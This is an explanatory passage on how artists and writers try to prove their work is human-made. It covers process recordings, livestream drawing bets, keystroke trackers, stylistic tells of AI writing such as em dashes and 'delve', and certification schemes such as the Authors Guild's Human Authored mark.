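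A time-lapse recording shows the canvas but not what was next to it. An artist could copy an AI-generated picture by hand from another screen, and the video would still be a true record of that person painting. Procreate lets users import a reference image that stays out of the video, which is useful for anyone working from a private photograph. Whether a hand-copied AI picture counts as human work depends on which parts of it people care about. The brushwork is human, but the composition, the lighting and perhaps the whole idea came from a model.

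Sketches are better evidence of where the idea came from, particularly if they include rejected versions. Creative Bloq's *This artist shouldn't have to prove that her Dungeons and Dragons art* reports that in June 2024, an artist who had painted a city scene for the game *Dungeons & Dragons* answered accusations of using AI by posting her original sketches, which viewers could compare with the final painting. However, someone can also draw a rough sketch from a finished AI image, and a sketch's date is hard to confirm unless somebody else received it earlier.

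Reference pictures are even weaker evidence, because they show only that somebody collected them. A Reddit moderator dismissed illustrator Ben Moran's offer of a Photoshop file, and a commenter told Moran that "reference boards are not proof". Parka Blogs, an art blog, agrees with the commenter.

According to the blog, showing the layers is the quickest option. Digital artists usually paint the line drawing, background and shadows on separate transparent layers. A client or fellow artist who opens the file can hide each layer to see what is underneath. One person in a Chinese art community described a suspicious file in which a highly finished detail had no underpainting. But someone can fake this evidence by cutting a generated picture into layers and painting plausible ones beneath it, and many honest artists merge their layers as they work, so they have little left to show.

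Creators can combine these kinds of evidence. The Japanese illustrator Rui Araizumi faced accusations of using AI in August 2023 after posting pictures in an unfamiliar style, and responded with videos of the process and screenshots of the layers. Automaton's *Famous Japanese illustrator accused of using AI generated art* (2023) treated the accusation as disproved. Faking such a response in 2023 would have taken a lot of work, because the video and the file had to agree with each other.

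A physical original can show signs of how it was made that a digital file can't. Someone holding an ink drawing can look for pencil lines under the ink, erased marks and corrections, and a painting has layers of paint. These signs rule out a picture printed straight from an image generator, but not a generated image that someone projected onto a canvas and painted over. Robots can also apply paint, as one did at Christie's AI auction. And most people see art online, where they can only look at a photograph of the original.

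### Drawing live in front of the accusers

A livestream makes some of these tricks harder, because viewers watch the picture appear in real time and can ask for things the artist hasn't prepared. For *But Can You Draw It Live?*, Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 members of a Chinese community that commissions anime-style character art. The community has developed the *AI duidu*, a livestreamed drawing bet for people suspected of using AI.

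Somebody publicly accuses an artist, and either side proposes the bet. The two sides agree on rules and usually deposit money with an intermediary, commonly two to three times what the artist charges for a commission. The artist then draws a new picture on a live stream. The accuser often chooses a subject that resembles the disputed work and reveals it only after the stream has begun, so that the artist has no time to generate an image. Some streams show only the artist's screen, while stricter ones also film the artist's hands, tablet and desk. Eligible artists and experienced clients then vote on whether the disputed picture involved AI, and the intermediary pays the winner.

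Voters pay more attention to technique than to whether the two pictures look alike. They look at how the artist sketches a first draft, chooses colours and handles faces and hair. An unusual mistake in the disputed picture can be informative if the artist repeats it in the live one. One accuser said that an artist had perfectly reproduced a typical AI error, copying "even the mistakes".

In one contest, 252 of 287 voters decided that the artist had used AI, and in another, 157 of 202 did. Nobody knows how often these majorities are right. The voters also weren't independent, since many had watched the same live chat. Organisers sometimes deleted hints from the chat or muted viewers who disagreed.

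Accusers win most of the bets. One interviewee thought that only ten or twenty artists had ever cleared their names this way. Another said this was because people rarely challenge an artist whose work has no visible problems. That could be true, but accusers would also win most bets if voters tended to side with them. The interviews aren't enough to decide between these explanations, because only three of the 17 interviewees had been the accused artist, and none had taken part in a bet that an artist won.

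Live drawing contests work best against people who can't draw. One interviewee said ten minutes of sketching could be enough to expose them. They would need years of practice to pass, whereas a skilled illustrator who used AI to save an afternoon can simply draw the picture live. The contest tests an artist's ability, which is only indirect evidence of how they made an earlier picture. Shen and colleagues heard about a well-known artist who was clearly skilled enough to have made the disputed image, but the livestream couldn't settle whether AI had retouched it.

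Even the strict version has loopholes. A camera can miss a reference picture, and some rules limited the brightness of the artist's screen because glare could hide an image underneath the drawing. Someone else could also do the drawing. One interviewee discovered that the person negotiating the bet was a spokesperson for another artist, who lived near an art academy.

Most interviewees still valued the bets, mainly as a deterrent. One called the livestream "a filter" and said it could not settle a case for good. Deposits add to the deterrent because the loser stands to lose money, but both sides have to trust the intermediary who holds them, and one intermediary disappeared with the money.

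### Drafts and typing records for writers

Human authorship is harder to prove for writing than for drawing. Copying a detailed illustration convincingly takes drawing skill, but almost anyone can retype a chatbot's story.

| Evidence | What it records | Who can check it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version history | Dated copies of a document as it grew | Anyone to whom the writer gives access | Whether the writer composed the words or retyped them |
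| Authorship tracker | Typing, pasting, deletions and time spent | An editor or teacher who receives the report | What was on the writer's phone or second screen |
| Handwritten draft | Crossings-out, insertions and handwriting | Someone who can examine the paper | When the writer made it, and from what source |

Online word processors such as Google Docs save a version history automatically. If 3,000 polished words appear in a document all at once, the writer pasted them from somewhere. This may be innocent, since some people write in one program and format in another, but an editor can ask where the text came from.

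Authorship trackers record how a text was written. Grammarly, a writing-assistance company, offers one that distinguishes typed, pasted and AI-generated text. Draftback, a browser extension, can replay the history of a Google document, so an editor can watch the writer abandon a paragraph, move a scene and return to fix the first line. Text retyped from another source tends to look different because it appears in its final order, with few changes beyond corrected typos.

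A patient person passing off AI writing as their own can fake the untidiness of real drafts by adding weak sentences and deleting them later. Software can also type out a prepared text slowly, with pauses and mistakes. A chatbot can write a rough first draft of its own polished story, so an earlier version alone doesn't prove that a person wrote it.

Retyping takes little time compared with what a writer might gain. At 40 words a minute, a 3,000-word story takes 75 minutes and a 90,000-word novel takes about 37 hours. Jerry Falade's lost publishing deal was worth $2 million. A typing record could still deter a student who wants to avoid an hour's work, but when so much money is at stake, it can't distinguish novelists who wrote their books from those who only retyped them, unless somebody examines how the text changed.

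Handwritten drafts have the same weakness, although copying a novel by hand takes much longer than typing it. Paper does preserve crossed-out words and margin notes, which a clean typed copy would lose. But it is hard to prove when someone wrote on it, so a notebook that an editor saw two years ago is far more convincing than one that turned up after the accusation.

When the Commonwealth Foundation investigated its regional prize winners, it sensibly combined drafts with interviews. A pretender would have to produce consistent drafts and then invent reasons for changes that a real writer can usually explain, such as why a character disappeared from the second draft. A well-prepared pretender could manage this, and a nervous or forgetful writer could do badly, so the interview works better as one piece of evidence than as a pass-or-fail test.

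### Software that works backwards from a finished picture

In the worked example, software cut the cost of faking a recording from 150 to 10. Such software has existed for several years, though most of it was made for other purposes. MIT CSAIL's *Using AI to recreate how artists painted their masterpieces* describes Timecraft, an early system that learned from more than 200 time-lapse videos posted online. Given a finished painting, it generated a video of how the artist had probably painted it.

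Paints-Undo, which appeared in July 2024, drew far more attention from digital artists. It turned a single finished image into a drawing sequence. According to the project's description, quoted by Boing Boing (2024), the sequence could include sketching, inking, shading, flipping the canvas and even changing the overall idea partway through. Viewers look for such changes of mind as a sign of a human at work. The project presented the software as a way to make future models more useful to artists, but Boing Boing suggested that people could use it to conceal that AI had made the finished work.

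Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2025) described a system that can recover an earlier stage of a drawing, such as the sketch, from the finished version. *Loomis Painter* (2025) adapted a video generator to start from the completed picture and gradually remove the paint. Played backwards, the video ends on exactly the right image, whereas the same model left out details when it generated the process forwards. By October 2026, *Painting Change Map as guidance for generating painting processes* (2026) listed half a dozen earlier systems of this kind.

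*Birth of a Painting* (2025) notes that generated recordings often lack consistency over time, and that the picture tends to change in patches instead of stroke by stroke. In October 2024, users of the social network X pointed out a similar flaw in a note they attached to an illustration posted with a time-lapse. The note, preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024), said that the video was probably a forgery because several separate areas changed at once, which no human could do.

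The note is an allegation, and its test could easily wrongly implicate honest artists, because adjusting the colour of a whole layer changes many areas at once and a sped-up video can skip the seconds between two brushstrokes. Confirmed forgeries are much harder to find than allegations, but they may not be rare, since a successful forgery never becomes a public case.

The belief that recordings can be forged has already affected artists. Before the drawing bets became common, suspected artists in the Chinese community posted process videos and shared their layer files. Interviewees told Shen and colleagues that this evidence gradually lost credibility as it became easier to fabricate, so people turned to live drawing. Within days of Paints-Undo's appearance, a user of the painting program Rebelle asked in the forum thread lolozori (2024), *Paints-undo AI can generate step-by step timelapes*,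 how anyone would now prove they had drawn a picture, and suggested that the program add a digital stamp to its recordings.

A stamp could show that the video came from the painting program and that nobody had altered it. That would rule out a generated recording, but it would not catch a person who copied an AI picture by hand while the program recorded.

Checking can make a cheap forgery risky again. Suppose faking still costs 10 and being believed is still worth 100, but a pretender whose fake is exposed loses 300 in refunds and future work. If the chance of exposure is *p*, the expected gain is 100(1 − *p*) − 10 − 300*p*, or 90 − 400*p*. This turns negative once *p* exceeds 22.5%, so checks can deter faking without catching most fakes. But they have to be accurate, because an honest painter whose odd-looking video was mistaken for a fake would also lose 300.

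### What showing the process does for trust and price

Artists have good reasons to expect that showing how they work will help. Many of the people Sultana and colleagues surveyed valued a visible process, and New York Cartoons (2025) argues that live drawing creates a connection because the audience sees a person make and correct mistakes.

Shen and colleagues summarise research on creative livestreams. In one project, interviews with artists and an analysis of their streams suggested that an unedited view of the work helps viewers trust the artist's skill. But follow-up research found that viewers lose interest because making art is slow, and that artists feel exposed. Many artists are reluctant to stream a whole piece.

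This evidence is about trust in people who chose to stream, often to audiences who already liked them. A suspicious audience can react differently. One accused artist in the Chinese community posted a video as proof, and an accuser objected that the picture hardly changed during the drafting stage. Another artist's video began with clean line work instead of a rough draft, and an accuser took that as further evidence of AI. An honest artist might have started recording late, or might draw that way. The recordings gave critics more material to examine, and probably made these artists look guiltier than silence would have.

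The effect on price is less certain. Shen and colleagues cite a survey in which 79% of respondents were unwilling to pay as much for AI art as for human art, and the experiments with labels found that people estimate a lower value for pictures they believe AI made. Both results suggest that artists can charge more if buyers believe a person made the work, but neither tests whether a time-lapse convinces buyers of that. A direct test would sell the same picture to three groups of buyers, one with a recording, one with only a statement that a person made it, and one with neither. Without the second group, the experiment couldn't show whether a recording raised the price because it convinced buyers that a person made the picture or because they enjoyed watching someone draw.

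A recording probably keeps a price from falling more often than it raises one. Buyers who already assume that a person painted a picture have no reason to pay more because a video confirms it, but the video gives buyers who were about to ask for a refund a reason to reconsider. If so, recordings would seem almost useless in an experiment with trusting participants, yet still be very valuable to an artist suspected of using AI.

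### Time, privacy and people without a record

Automatic recording takes almost no effort, but finding and editing the files and answering questions about them takes time. Parka Blogs calls it "kinda sad" that artists now have to create proof as well as art. Creative Bloq's *The Square Enix AI fiasco* argues that everyone who makes things should start documenting the process. Its example is a *Kingdom Hearts* game collection, whose cover people were calling AI-generated within hours of seeing it. Keeping such records is easier for a large publisher, which can assign someone to do it, than for a freelancer who charges $40 for a portrait and can't spend two hours proving who drew it.

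Live tests are much harder on artists. One accused artist drew for four hours after a full day's work, and viewers' early mockery ruined her concentration. She had refused to show her hands and surroundings on camera because she found the demand degrading. Another bet limited bathroom breaks to five minutes. Some artists avoided correcting their lines in case viewers found the corrections suspicious, so the tests changed the habits they were supposed to reveal. Another accused artist went to the police after online abuse connected with a bet that never took place, and the police opened a case.

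Streaming can also expose unfinished work to theft. In October 2022, a viewer took a half-finished fan drawing from an artist's livestream, used an image generator to complete it, and posted the result before the artist had finished. The viewer then accused the artist of copying.

The main privacy problem for writers is that a keystroke record can preserve text they deleted, such as a cruel first version of a sentence, the real name of a person in a memoir, or a journalist's confidential source. It also shows when someone works and how long they pause, which an employer could use for purposes unrelated to AI. Writers who voluntarily share a record after an accusation can decide who sees it, but students and employees who have to keep a tracker running have much less choice and may write more cautiously as a result.

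Process evidence also favours people who work in a steady, visible sequence. Shen and colleagues point out that live tests may disadvantage artists who need breaks, long reflection or many separate attempts. A poet who composes in their head and types the poem once leaves a version history like that of someone copying a chatbot's text from another screen. Someone who dictates because of a disability may produce long passages that appear all at once. A collage artist or a writer who burns old notebooks has little evidence of their process, and few people have recordings of work they finished before anyone asked for proof.

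Changing style has also become risky. Araizumi's accusers reacted to an unfamiliar style, and people in the Chinese community also treat inconsistency with an artist's earlier work as a warning sign. A large archive of sketches can prove that an artist's old style is genuine, but it helps little with a new one.

Clients could reduce this burden by agreeing with creators on the evidence before work begins. Many illustrators already send a rough sketch for approval and then a version with flat colours. If the client keeps those messages, both sides have dated evidence stored by someone other than the artist, and the artist doesn't have to film anything. That is probably enough for a $40 portrait. A publisher offering a large advance can reasonably ask to see and discuss drafts, provided that writers without a version history can offer a notebook, a dictated recording or a conversation instead.

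## Writers who avoid phrasing associated with AI

Most readers never see a writer's drafts and judge only the finished text. Some writers therefore try to make their text look human by leaving out AI tells, the features that people take as signs of a chatbot. Cutting an em dash is much easier than keeping a record of every draft, but somebody hiding a chatbot's work can do it just as easily.

### The tells in a short passage

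This invented paragraph contains most of the famous ones:

> The old bakery isn't just a shop — it's a testament to patience, craft, and community. Visitors who delve into its history will discover a vibrant tapestry of flavours, stories, and memories.

The first sentence rejects a modest description to make room for a grander one, and an em dash joins the two halves. Both sentences end in a group of three. "Testament", "delve", "vibrant" and "tapestry" all appear on the list of typical AI vocabulary that Bestvater and colleagues used in their study of the web. A quick edit gets rid of all this:

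> The old bakery is a shop that shows patience and craft. Visitors who look into its history will find many flavours and stories.

The tells have gone, but the reader still learns nothing about the bakery. A better rewrite needs facts:

> The bakery opened in 1931 and still uses its first oven. The left side runs hot, so the rye goes on the right.

Someone who works at the bakery could write this version. A chatbot could also write it, either by using an oven the user mentioned in the prompt or by inventing one.

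People used phrasing now associated with AI long before chatbots existed. The "not X, it's Y" construction is a figure from classical rhetoric called epanorthosis. *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history* (Dolan, 2026) describes early signs that models overuse it in some genres and underuse it in others. Advertisers like it too. In May 2026, Nike posted about the tennis player Jannik Sinner, "This isn't just history — it's his story in the making." *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* (Drucker, 2026) reports that social media users accused the company of using AI. The post contains two of the best-known tells of AI writing, the "not X, it's Y" construction and the em dash, but a human copywriter could easily have written it.

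### Why models overuse them

Models exaggerate habits that are common in their training text, but Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, proposes a more specific cause for their use of the em dash. Much of that text is in Markdown, which uses hyphens and other symbols to mark lists, headings and breaks in plain text. Freeburg suggests that models learn from this to use dashes as boundaries between ideas. When a user asks for ordinary paragraphs, the model drops the lists and headings but can still use em dashes.

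To test this, Freeburg had twelve models write 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics, then write them again with an instruction to use no Markdown. The instruction removed nearly all the formatting, but several models still used em dashes. Without the instruction, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1. Meta's Llama models used none. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.2.

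The Llama result suggests that the later training on people's ratings of answers affects em dash use more than the text a model first learns from. Before that training, one Llama model used 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words, and afterwards it used none. Even the earlier figure was far below the human average, so learning from Markdown hadn't made that model overuse the dash. If raters at other companies liked answers that looked polished, their ratings could have led those companies' models to use more em dashes.

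Ratings may also explain why AI-generated text contains so many contrasts. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) examines the phrase "rather than" in research papers on language technology. In public collections of ratings, people and AI judges who compared two answers to the same prompt tended to prefer answers that contained the phrase. The researchers suspect that training on these choices spreads the habit. One contrast can make an answer sound careful, but raters who compare single answers don't see the repetition that makes the twentieth contrast in a long paper irritating. The habit of listing things in threes could spread in the same way.

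This explanation is plausible but unproven. Zamaraeva and colleagues also examined Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. The model used "rather than" no more often after learning from ratings than before. The commercial models use the phrase heavily, but outside researchers can't inspect how companies trained them.

### How common the tells have become

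Bestvater and colleagues counted several tells on English-language web pages published after ChatGPT's release. The table gives average uses per 10,000 words.

| Feature | First half of 2023 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Em dash | 5.8 | 11.2 |
| Comma before the last item in a list | 34.0 | 55.5 |
| Typical AI vocabulary | 11.9 | 26.0 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 2.4 |

Em dashes have become roughly twice as common, rising from about one every 1,700 words to one every 900. The "it's not just X, it's Y" pattern has become nearly three times as common, but it still appears only about once every 4,200 words, so a page without it could easily be AI-written.

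AI vocabulary nearly doubled within 2023, while em dashes were no more common in 2024 than in early 2023 and then rose quickly. Both the vocabulary and the "not just" pattern peaked in late 2025 and fell slightly in 2026, though changes that small could be chance. The counts combine pages written by people with pages written by chatbots, so the change in the average page does not show whether any human writer's style has changed.

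Phrases that are less well known as signs of AI writing can spread faster than the well-known ones. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that "rather than" became about seven times as common in language-technology papers between 2019 and 2026, while "not X but Y" rose only modestly. "Instead of", which means much the same as "rather than", became less common.

### What people say they have changed

In a survey of more than 12,600 people in the United States, Britain, the European Union and Latin America, 46% worried that readers could mistake their writing for AI, and 39% had changed how they write to avoid sounding like it, according to TechRadar's *Study finds people are starting to fear sounding like AI*.

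The survey comes from Use.AI, whose service gives customers access to several developers' chatbots. The company benefits from publicity, and perhaps from the idea that people are too hard on AI users. TechRadar doesn't explain how Use.AI found its respondents, so the 39% may not hold for the general public.

It is also unclear what the 39% did. Use.AI presents them as people who alter their own messages, posts and work documents, but TechRadar describes people who edit a chatbot's output to make it sound human. Someone who does either could truthfully have answered yes to the survey. People who alter their own writing are trying to avoid being wrongly accused of using AI, while those who edit a chatbot's output may be trying to hide that they used it.

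Other people say they are drifting towards AI's style. HR Reporter's *'We're becoming statistically boring'* reports that in a June 2026 survey of 921 American workers by the website Omni Calculator, nearly one in three said they catch themselves writing in an "AI style" when they aren't using AI. In Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026), the researcher Morteza Dehghani says that even people who don't use chatbots begin to write like them, because chatbots' predictable style has come to sound authoritative.

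Self-reports like these can't show how much anyone's prose has changed, because people are poor judges of their own habits. *Writing in Symbiosis* (2025) measured texts directly, using scores based on how well language models predict them. In early 2023, both social media posts and formal writing moved towards the style of AI. From late 2023 into 2024, they moved part of the way back, by 18% from the peak for social media and 12% for formal writing. The paper attributes the reversal to writers deliberately avoiding a style that had become embarrassing. That may be right, but the scores don't measure motive, and they could have changed in a similar way if people had kept using chatbots whose style had changed.

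Zamaraeva and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing the first and latest versions of 793 papers from 2026. Reviewers in the field had begun to complain about needless contrasts, so authors had a good reason to cut them. But "rather than" was slightly more common in the latest versions than in the first, so most authors weren't removing this sign of AI writing when they revised.

### Why "delve" rose and fell

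The word "delve" became far more common in research papers after ChatGPT's release, and then became less common. Either authors started to avoid it, or newer models stopped producing it.

In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) argue that some researchers avoid words associated with AI. They counted words in the abstracts of about 1.3 million scientific papers from 2018 to 2024. In March and April 2024, other researchers published lists of words that ChatGPT overused, including "intricate", "pivotal" and "realm". The listed words began to appear less often in April. Another team had attributed the decline to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May. Geng and Trotta reply that GPT-4o came out too late to explain it, since researchers would have needed time to write papers with the new model before it could affect their abstracts.

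They also found that "significant" kept becoming more common, although their earlier paper had identified it as a word ChatGPT overuses. That paper had received much less attention than other lists of such words, and "significant" is too ordinary to make a reader suspicious. Meanwhile, "is" and "are", which ChatGPT uses less than people do, kept becoming rarer. This is what one would expect if authors were still using chatbots and removing only the words they knew readers associated with AI.

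An author who has ChatGPT write an abstract and then deletes "delve" from it counts as avoiding the word in this sense, so the decline is weak evidence that people changed how they write unaided. The argument about timing covers only the release of GPT-4o, and companies can change a model's behaviour between major releases.

Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues favour the other explanation in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026). They analysed the full text of 14,262 papers from 44 meetings of CHI, a large conference on how people interact with computers, held between 1982 and 2026. "Delve" appeared 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026. The 2024 rise was nearly as large in papers that never mention language models, so researchers quoting chatbots didn't cause it.

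Of 17 marker words from an earlier study, 11 were more than twice as common in 2024 as in 2021–2022. By 2026, only six of the 17 were at least twice as common as in 2021–2022. Kosch and colleagues also write that seven of the 11 had fallen below their original level. At most four of the 11 could therefore be among the six, so either at least two other words doubled after 2024 or one of the counts is wrong. Either way, a list of AI words that worked in 2024 was out of date by 2026.

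Kosch and colleagues doubt that marker words declined because authors were avoiding them, since some became less common and others didn't. That unevenness isn't strong evidence, because Geng and Trotta's account also predicts it, with the most notorious words declining first. The rise of "underscore" is better evidence for the doubt. People widely took the word as a sign of AI, just like "delve", but its use rose from 0.12 per 10,000 words to 0.83 in 2024 and 1.23 in 2026. Authors who were removing suspicious words would probably have cut it too.

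Neither study checked what models were producing over the period. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a later study by the marketing agency Graphite, compared 10,000 human articles with 90,000 articles by nine models on the same topics. The average strength of 11 well-known tells fell by 21% to 50% between older and newer models from the same company. Such tells can clearly weaken in newer models, but this comparison doesn't reach back to the spring of 2024.

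Authors' editing and changes in the models probably both explain the decline, but in different periods. The decline began so soon after the word lists appeared that authors' editing is the most likely cause. By 2026, many more people were writing with AI, and it is unlikely that nearly all of them were deleting "delve" by hand, so changes in the models must account for much of the later result. The two causes also influence each other. Freeburg notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly acknowledged adjusting ChatGPT's em dashes in response to users' preferences.

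"Delve" may have become less common in published papers because chatbots used it less or because authors removed it. Researchers could test this by running archived versions of the chatbots from each month of 2024 on the same set of abstracts. If the chatbots still used "delve" often after it had become less common in papers, that would suggest authors were removing it.

### The em dash kept rising

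Em dashes have become much more common in medical research, which suggests that most authors are not avoiding every well-known sign of AI writing. *em—ergence of the em—dash* (Czuma, 2026) examined the Discussion sections of 69,632 papers posted on medRxiv, a site where health researchers share work before peer review. The share with at least one em dash rose from 4.23% before ChatGPT's release to 11.58% afterwards.

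The share rose sharply late in the period that average covers, from 4.4% in 2023 to 8.0% in 2024 and 20.3% in 2025. In the first four months of 2026 it was 20.9%, so it may be levelling off. Czuma chose the Discussion because authors write it most freely. Em dashes remained very rare in the standard statements at the end of each paper, where they should also have spread if a change in word processors or the site's software had caused the rise.

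CHI papers show a similar increase. Kosch and colleagues counted every kind of dash between words and found 1.2 per 1,000 words in 2025 and 2.1 in 2026, more than in any earlier year. They interpret the 2026 increase cautiously because it is based on a single conference.

These figures show that too few people avoided em dashes to offset the people adding them. Some authors may still have avoided them. If ten authors in a hundred gave up em dashes while twenty others began pasting in text from a chatbot, the total would still rise. Researchers may have heard about "delve" but not about punctuation, or they may not have thought a dash was worth removing.

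### What avoidance can prove

Proof that a human wrote something has to be harder to produce for people passing off AI writing as their own than for honest writers. Avoiding phrasing associated with AI is often easier for them. A novelist who has used em dashes for thirty years has to rethink many sentences to avoid them, while someone passing off a chatbot's story can remove them all with a search-and-replace or ask the chatbot not to use them.

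Asking a model to avoid certain words or punctuation doesn't always work. Freeburg found that some models kept producing em dashes after being explicitly told not to. Geng and Trotta told a small OpenAI model not to use "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" or "showcasing" when it revised abstracts, and the words became less frequent but didn't disappear. A user can easily delete any that remain.

The newest models rarely need to be told to avoid phrasing associated with AI. According to Druck, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT, and well-known signs of AI writing overall 29% less often. Anthropic's model has also nearly stopped using em dashes, Franzen reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (2026). An article with no em dashes is now more typical of Astra than of a human author, so writers who remove them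 may make their work look slightly more like the latest chatbot's.

An em dash is also weak evidence that a writer used AI. Among medRxiv papers from 2025 whose authors declared using AI, 32% had an em dash in the Discussion, compared with 20% of the other papers. An editor who relied on dashes would miss about two-thirds of the declared users and suspect a fifth of everyone else, though some of that fifth had probably used AI without declaring it.

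New tells replace the old ones. Druck found that Astra uses "rather than", "not simply" and similar corrections about 12 times as often as human writers. Claude Opus 5 uses the pattern "less like a … and more like" about 105 times as often. Franzen's article reports that Opus 5.5 uses 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns at least twice as often as people do. Nobody could memorise them all, and many would be out of date by the next model. Only 45% of the tells that Druck found in Astra and its predecessor appeared in both.

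Avoiding these phrases therefore works mainly on readers who look for the best-known signs of AI writing. It can prevent a careless accusation in the comments under a blog post, which may be all the writer wants. It is much less effective against a good detector, or against the experienced readers who could recognise AI articles even when the text was meant to sound human, because both rely on many features at once. Pointing out that a text contains no em dashes also doesn't rebut a serious accusation.

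### Mistakes on purpose

Some writers go further and make their prose worse. TechRadar describes people who add small imperfections and shorten their sentences so that the result won't look too perfect. Others might leave in a typo, start a message in lower case or add slang.

This has some basis, since Druck found human articles more personable and informal than AI ones. But no experiment cited here tested whether a planted mistake makes readers more likely to believe that a person wrote something. In a survey by Morgenstern and colleagues, Vermont students disagreed about whether mistakes suggest AI, so a typo could reassure some readers and make others suspicious. A model can also add typos on request.

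How much a mistake matters depends on who makes it and where. It does no harm in a text to a friend, but in a job application or a manuscript, it may make the writer seem careless. A well-known author can probably get away with a misspelling that an editor would count against a beginner or someone writing in a second language. Beginners and second-language writers also have the most reason to make mistakes on purpose, because readers may unfairly suspect them of using AI and weaker detectors may wrongly flag their work.

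Informality is less risky when it suits the occasion. A columnist who writes a bit more like they talk may even gain readers, but a medical researcher can't write that way in a paper on drug side effects.

### Whether to give up the em dash

The best argument for keeping the em dash is that it can interrupt a sentence more sharply than a comma and less formally than brackets. Some people have always used it heavily. In Freeburg's eight human essays, the rate ranged from 0.33 to 17 per 1,000 words, and the highest figure is well above GPT-4.1's average. Chatbots are trained on human writing, so writers who give up every habit that chatbots pick up will have to keep changing their style.

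The argument for dropping the em dash is practical. Readers react to it, rightly or wrongly, and a comma or full stop will often do instead. A freelancer writing for a nervous client may reasonably avoid the dash to prevent a conversation about AI, but a decision made for one client doesn't make the dash bad style.

Other tells are worth cutting no matter who wrote them. Two researchers on Zamaraeva's team judged a thousand uses of "rather than" without knowing which papers they came from. They found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying, but in a random sample from 2026, one was annoyed by 8% and the other by 12%. They rarely agreed on which ones. Still, they estimated that about half of 2026 papers contain at least one use that would annoy a given reader. The annoying uses tended to belittle the rejected alternative, and often rejected something nobody had proposed. A sentence like "we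 use real data rather than guesswork" wastes the reader's time even if a person worked hard on it. So does "isn't just a shop" in the bakery paragraph, since nobody had called the bakery just a shop.

Confident writers are the most likely to have to change their habits to avoid dashes. YouGov found in August 2025 that 41% of American adults say they use dashes at least somewhat often. The figure was 54% among those who called themselves very good writers and 21% among those who said they were not very good or not at all good. The poll asked about dashes in general, so some people may have had hyphens in mind, and it relied on respondents' own opinion of their writing.

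## Human-made labels, certificates and platform rules

A writer can state on the cover that a person wrote the book, rather than rely on style to show it. Anyone can print that statement, so its value depends on what backs it up. Some labeling schemes rely on the creator's word alone, while others use a contract with penalties, an inspection of the work, or a digital signature in the file.

### A contract with penalties

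The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, runs the best-documented scheme for books. It launched the Human Authored mark for its members in January 2025, and in March 2026 opened it to anyone with a book published in the United States. By then, more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles, according to Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Opens Human Authored Certification to All U.S. Authors and Publishers* (2026). That is a small number compared with the sample of self-published genre novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues checked for AI text, which was nearly three times as large.

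The Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* allows only a trivial amount of AI-generated text in a certified book. An author can accept a spell-checker's corrections to single words, but having AI rewrite whole sentences makes the book ineligible. AI can produce the index, the table of contents and ideas for the title, because the certification mark covers only the body of the book. However, authors may not put the mark on an AI-generated cover.

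Authors sign a licence promising that they have kept to these rules. Only non-members pay $10 per title and prove their identity to an outside company, according to the Authors Guild's *Human Authored Certification*. Each title gets a number in a public database, so readers can check whether a mark on a cover is genuine. The Guild owns the mark, so an author who puts it on an AI-written book infringes a trademark and breaks a contract. The Guild says it will take legal action and work with shops to remove such books.

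But the Authors Guild doesn't read the manuscripts. Its chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, told Publishers Weekly that the fee and the procedure are enough to deter scammers, because they don't "put a lot of effort into things". That is plausible for somebody who uploads 500 generated books hoping to earn $5 from each, since the fee would wipe out the profit. The Guild also normally limits authors to ten titles a year.

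The $10 fee won't deter someone with high hopes for a single AI-written novel. Honest and dishonest authors pay the same amount, so the fee alone can't distinguish between them as a costly signal would. Only the penalty falls more heavily on dishonest authors. If the mark brought in an extra $500 in sales and exposure cost $10,000, a false claim would be profitable, on average, if the chance of exposure were below about 5%.

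Some critics call the Authors Guild's certification an honour system. The Guild replies that publishers also rely on authors' written promises that their books are original. However, an editor may spend months working on a manuscript with its author, while the Guild sees neither the text nor the drafts.

The Guild also says it knows of no truly reliable test for AI text. That is fair for light AI editing, but less so for fully AI-generated text. If a detector wrongly flagged one in 1,000 human-written books, it would flag about five out of 5,000. The Guild could ask those authors for drafts before deciding.

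Certification is hardest for books with many authors, because every contributor has to sign. Certifying an anthology by 20 non-members costs $200, and the book can't be certified until all 20 finish the paperwork.

### Two British schemes

The Society of Authors, the Guild's British counterpart, launched its own Human Authored logo in March 2026. Authors sign a declaration that they did not use a generative model to produce the work, and readers can search a database of registered books, according to *AI and Copyright*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin. The scheme allows AI for "assistive purposes" such as spelling, research and brainstorming. Registration is free, according to the Australian Society of Authors' *The latest AI developments* (2026).

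The British logo doesn't cover books first published before 2020, while the American scheme accepts books of any age. Edwards (2026) explains in *Proud to be a Human Author* that only the author's most recent books qualify for the British logo because of this cutoff. The older books hardly need a logo, since they were published before ChatGPT existed.

Books By People, a British company, certifies publishers instead of individual titles. It examines sample books and asks how the publisher's editors work, then lets the publisher put a stamp on its covers. Four independent publishers had joined by October 2025, according to Publishers Weekly's *Frankfurt Book Fair 2025 Identity Stamps* (2025). Applying is free, and approved publishers pay an annual fee based on how many titles they publish (Books By People's *Become a Certified Publisher*).

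This check is more demanding than a signature because somebody outside the publishing house looks at actual books. But the stamp can appear on books that the company never examined, and an author can deceive a careful publisher. The company earns its annual fee only from publishers it approves, which gives it a reason not to be too strict. Self-published authors would have to find another scheme.

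Books By People refuses to use AI detectors because it considers them too easy to fool and too prone to mistakes. The newsroom tool Made by Humans does use detection software to check articles. Publications that use the tool can earn a badge, which AOP's *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool* describes as a sign of responsible AI use. Given the tool's name, a reader could easily take the badge to mean that no AI was involved.

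### The creator's word

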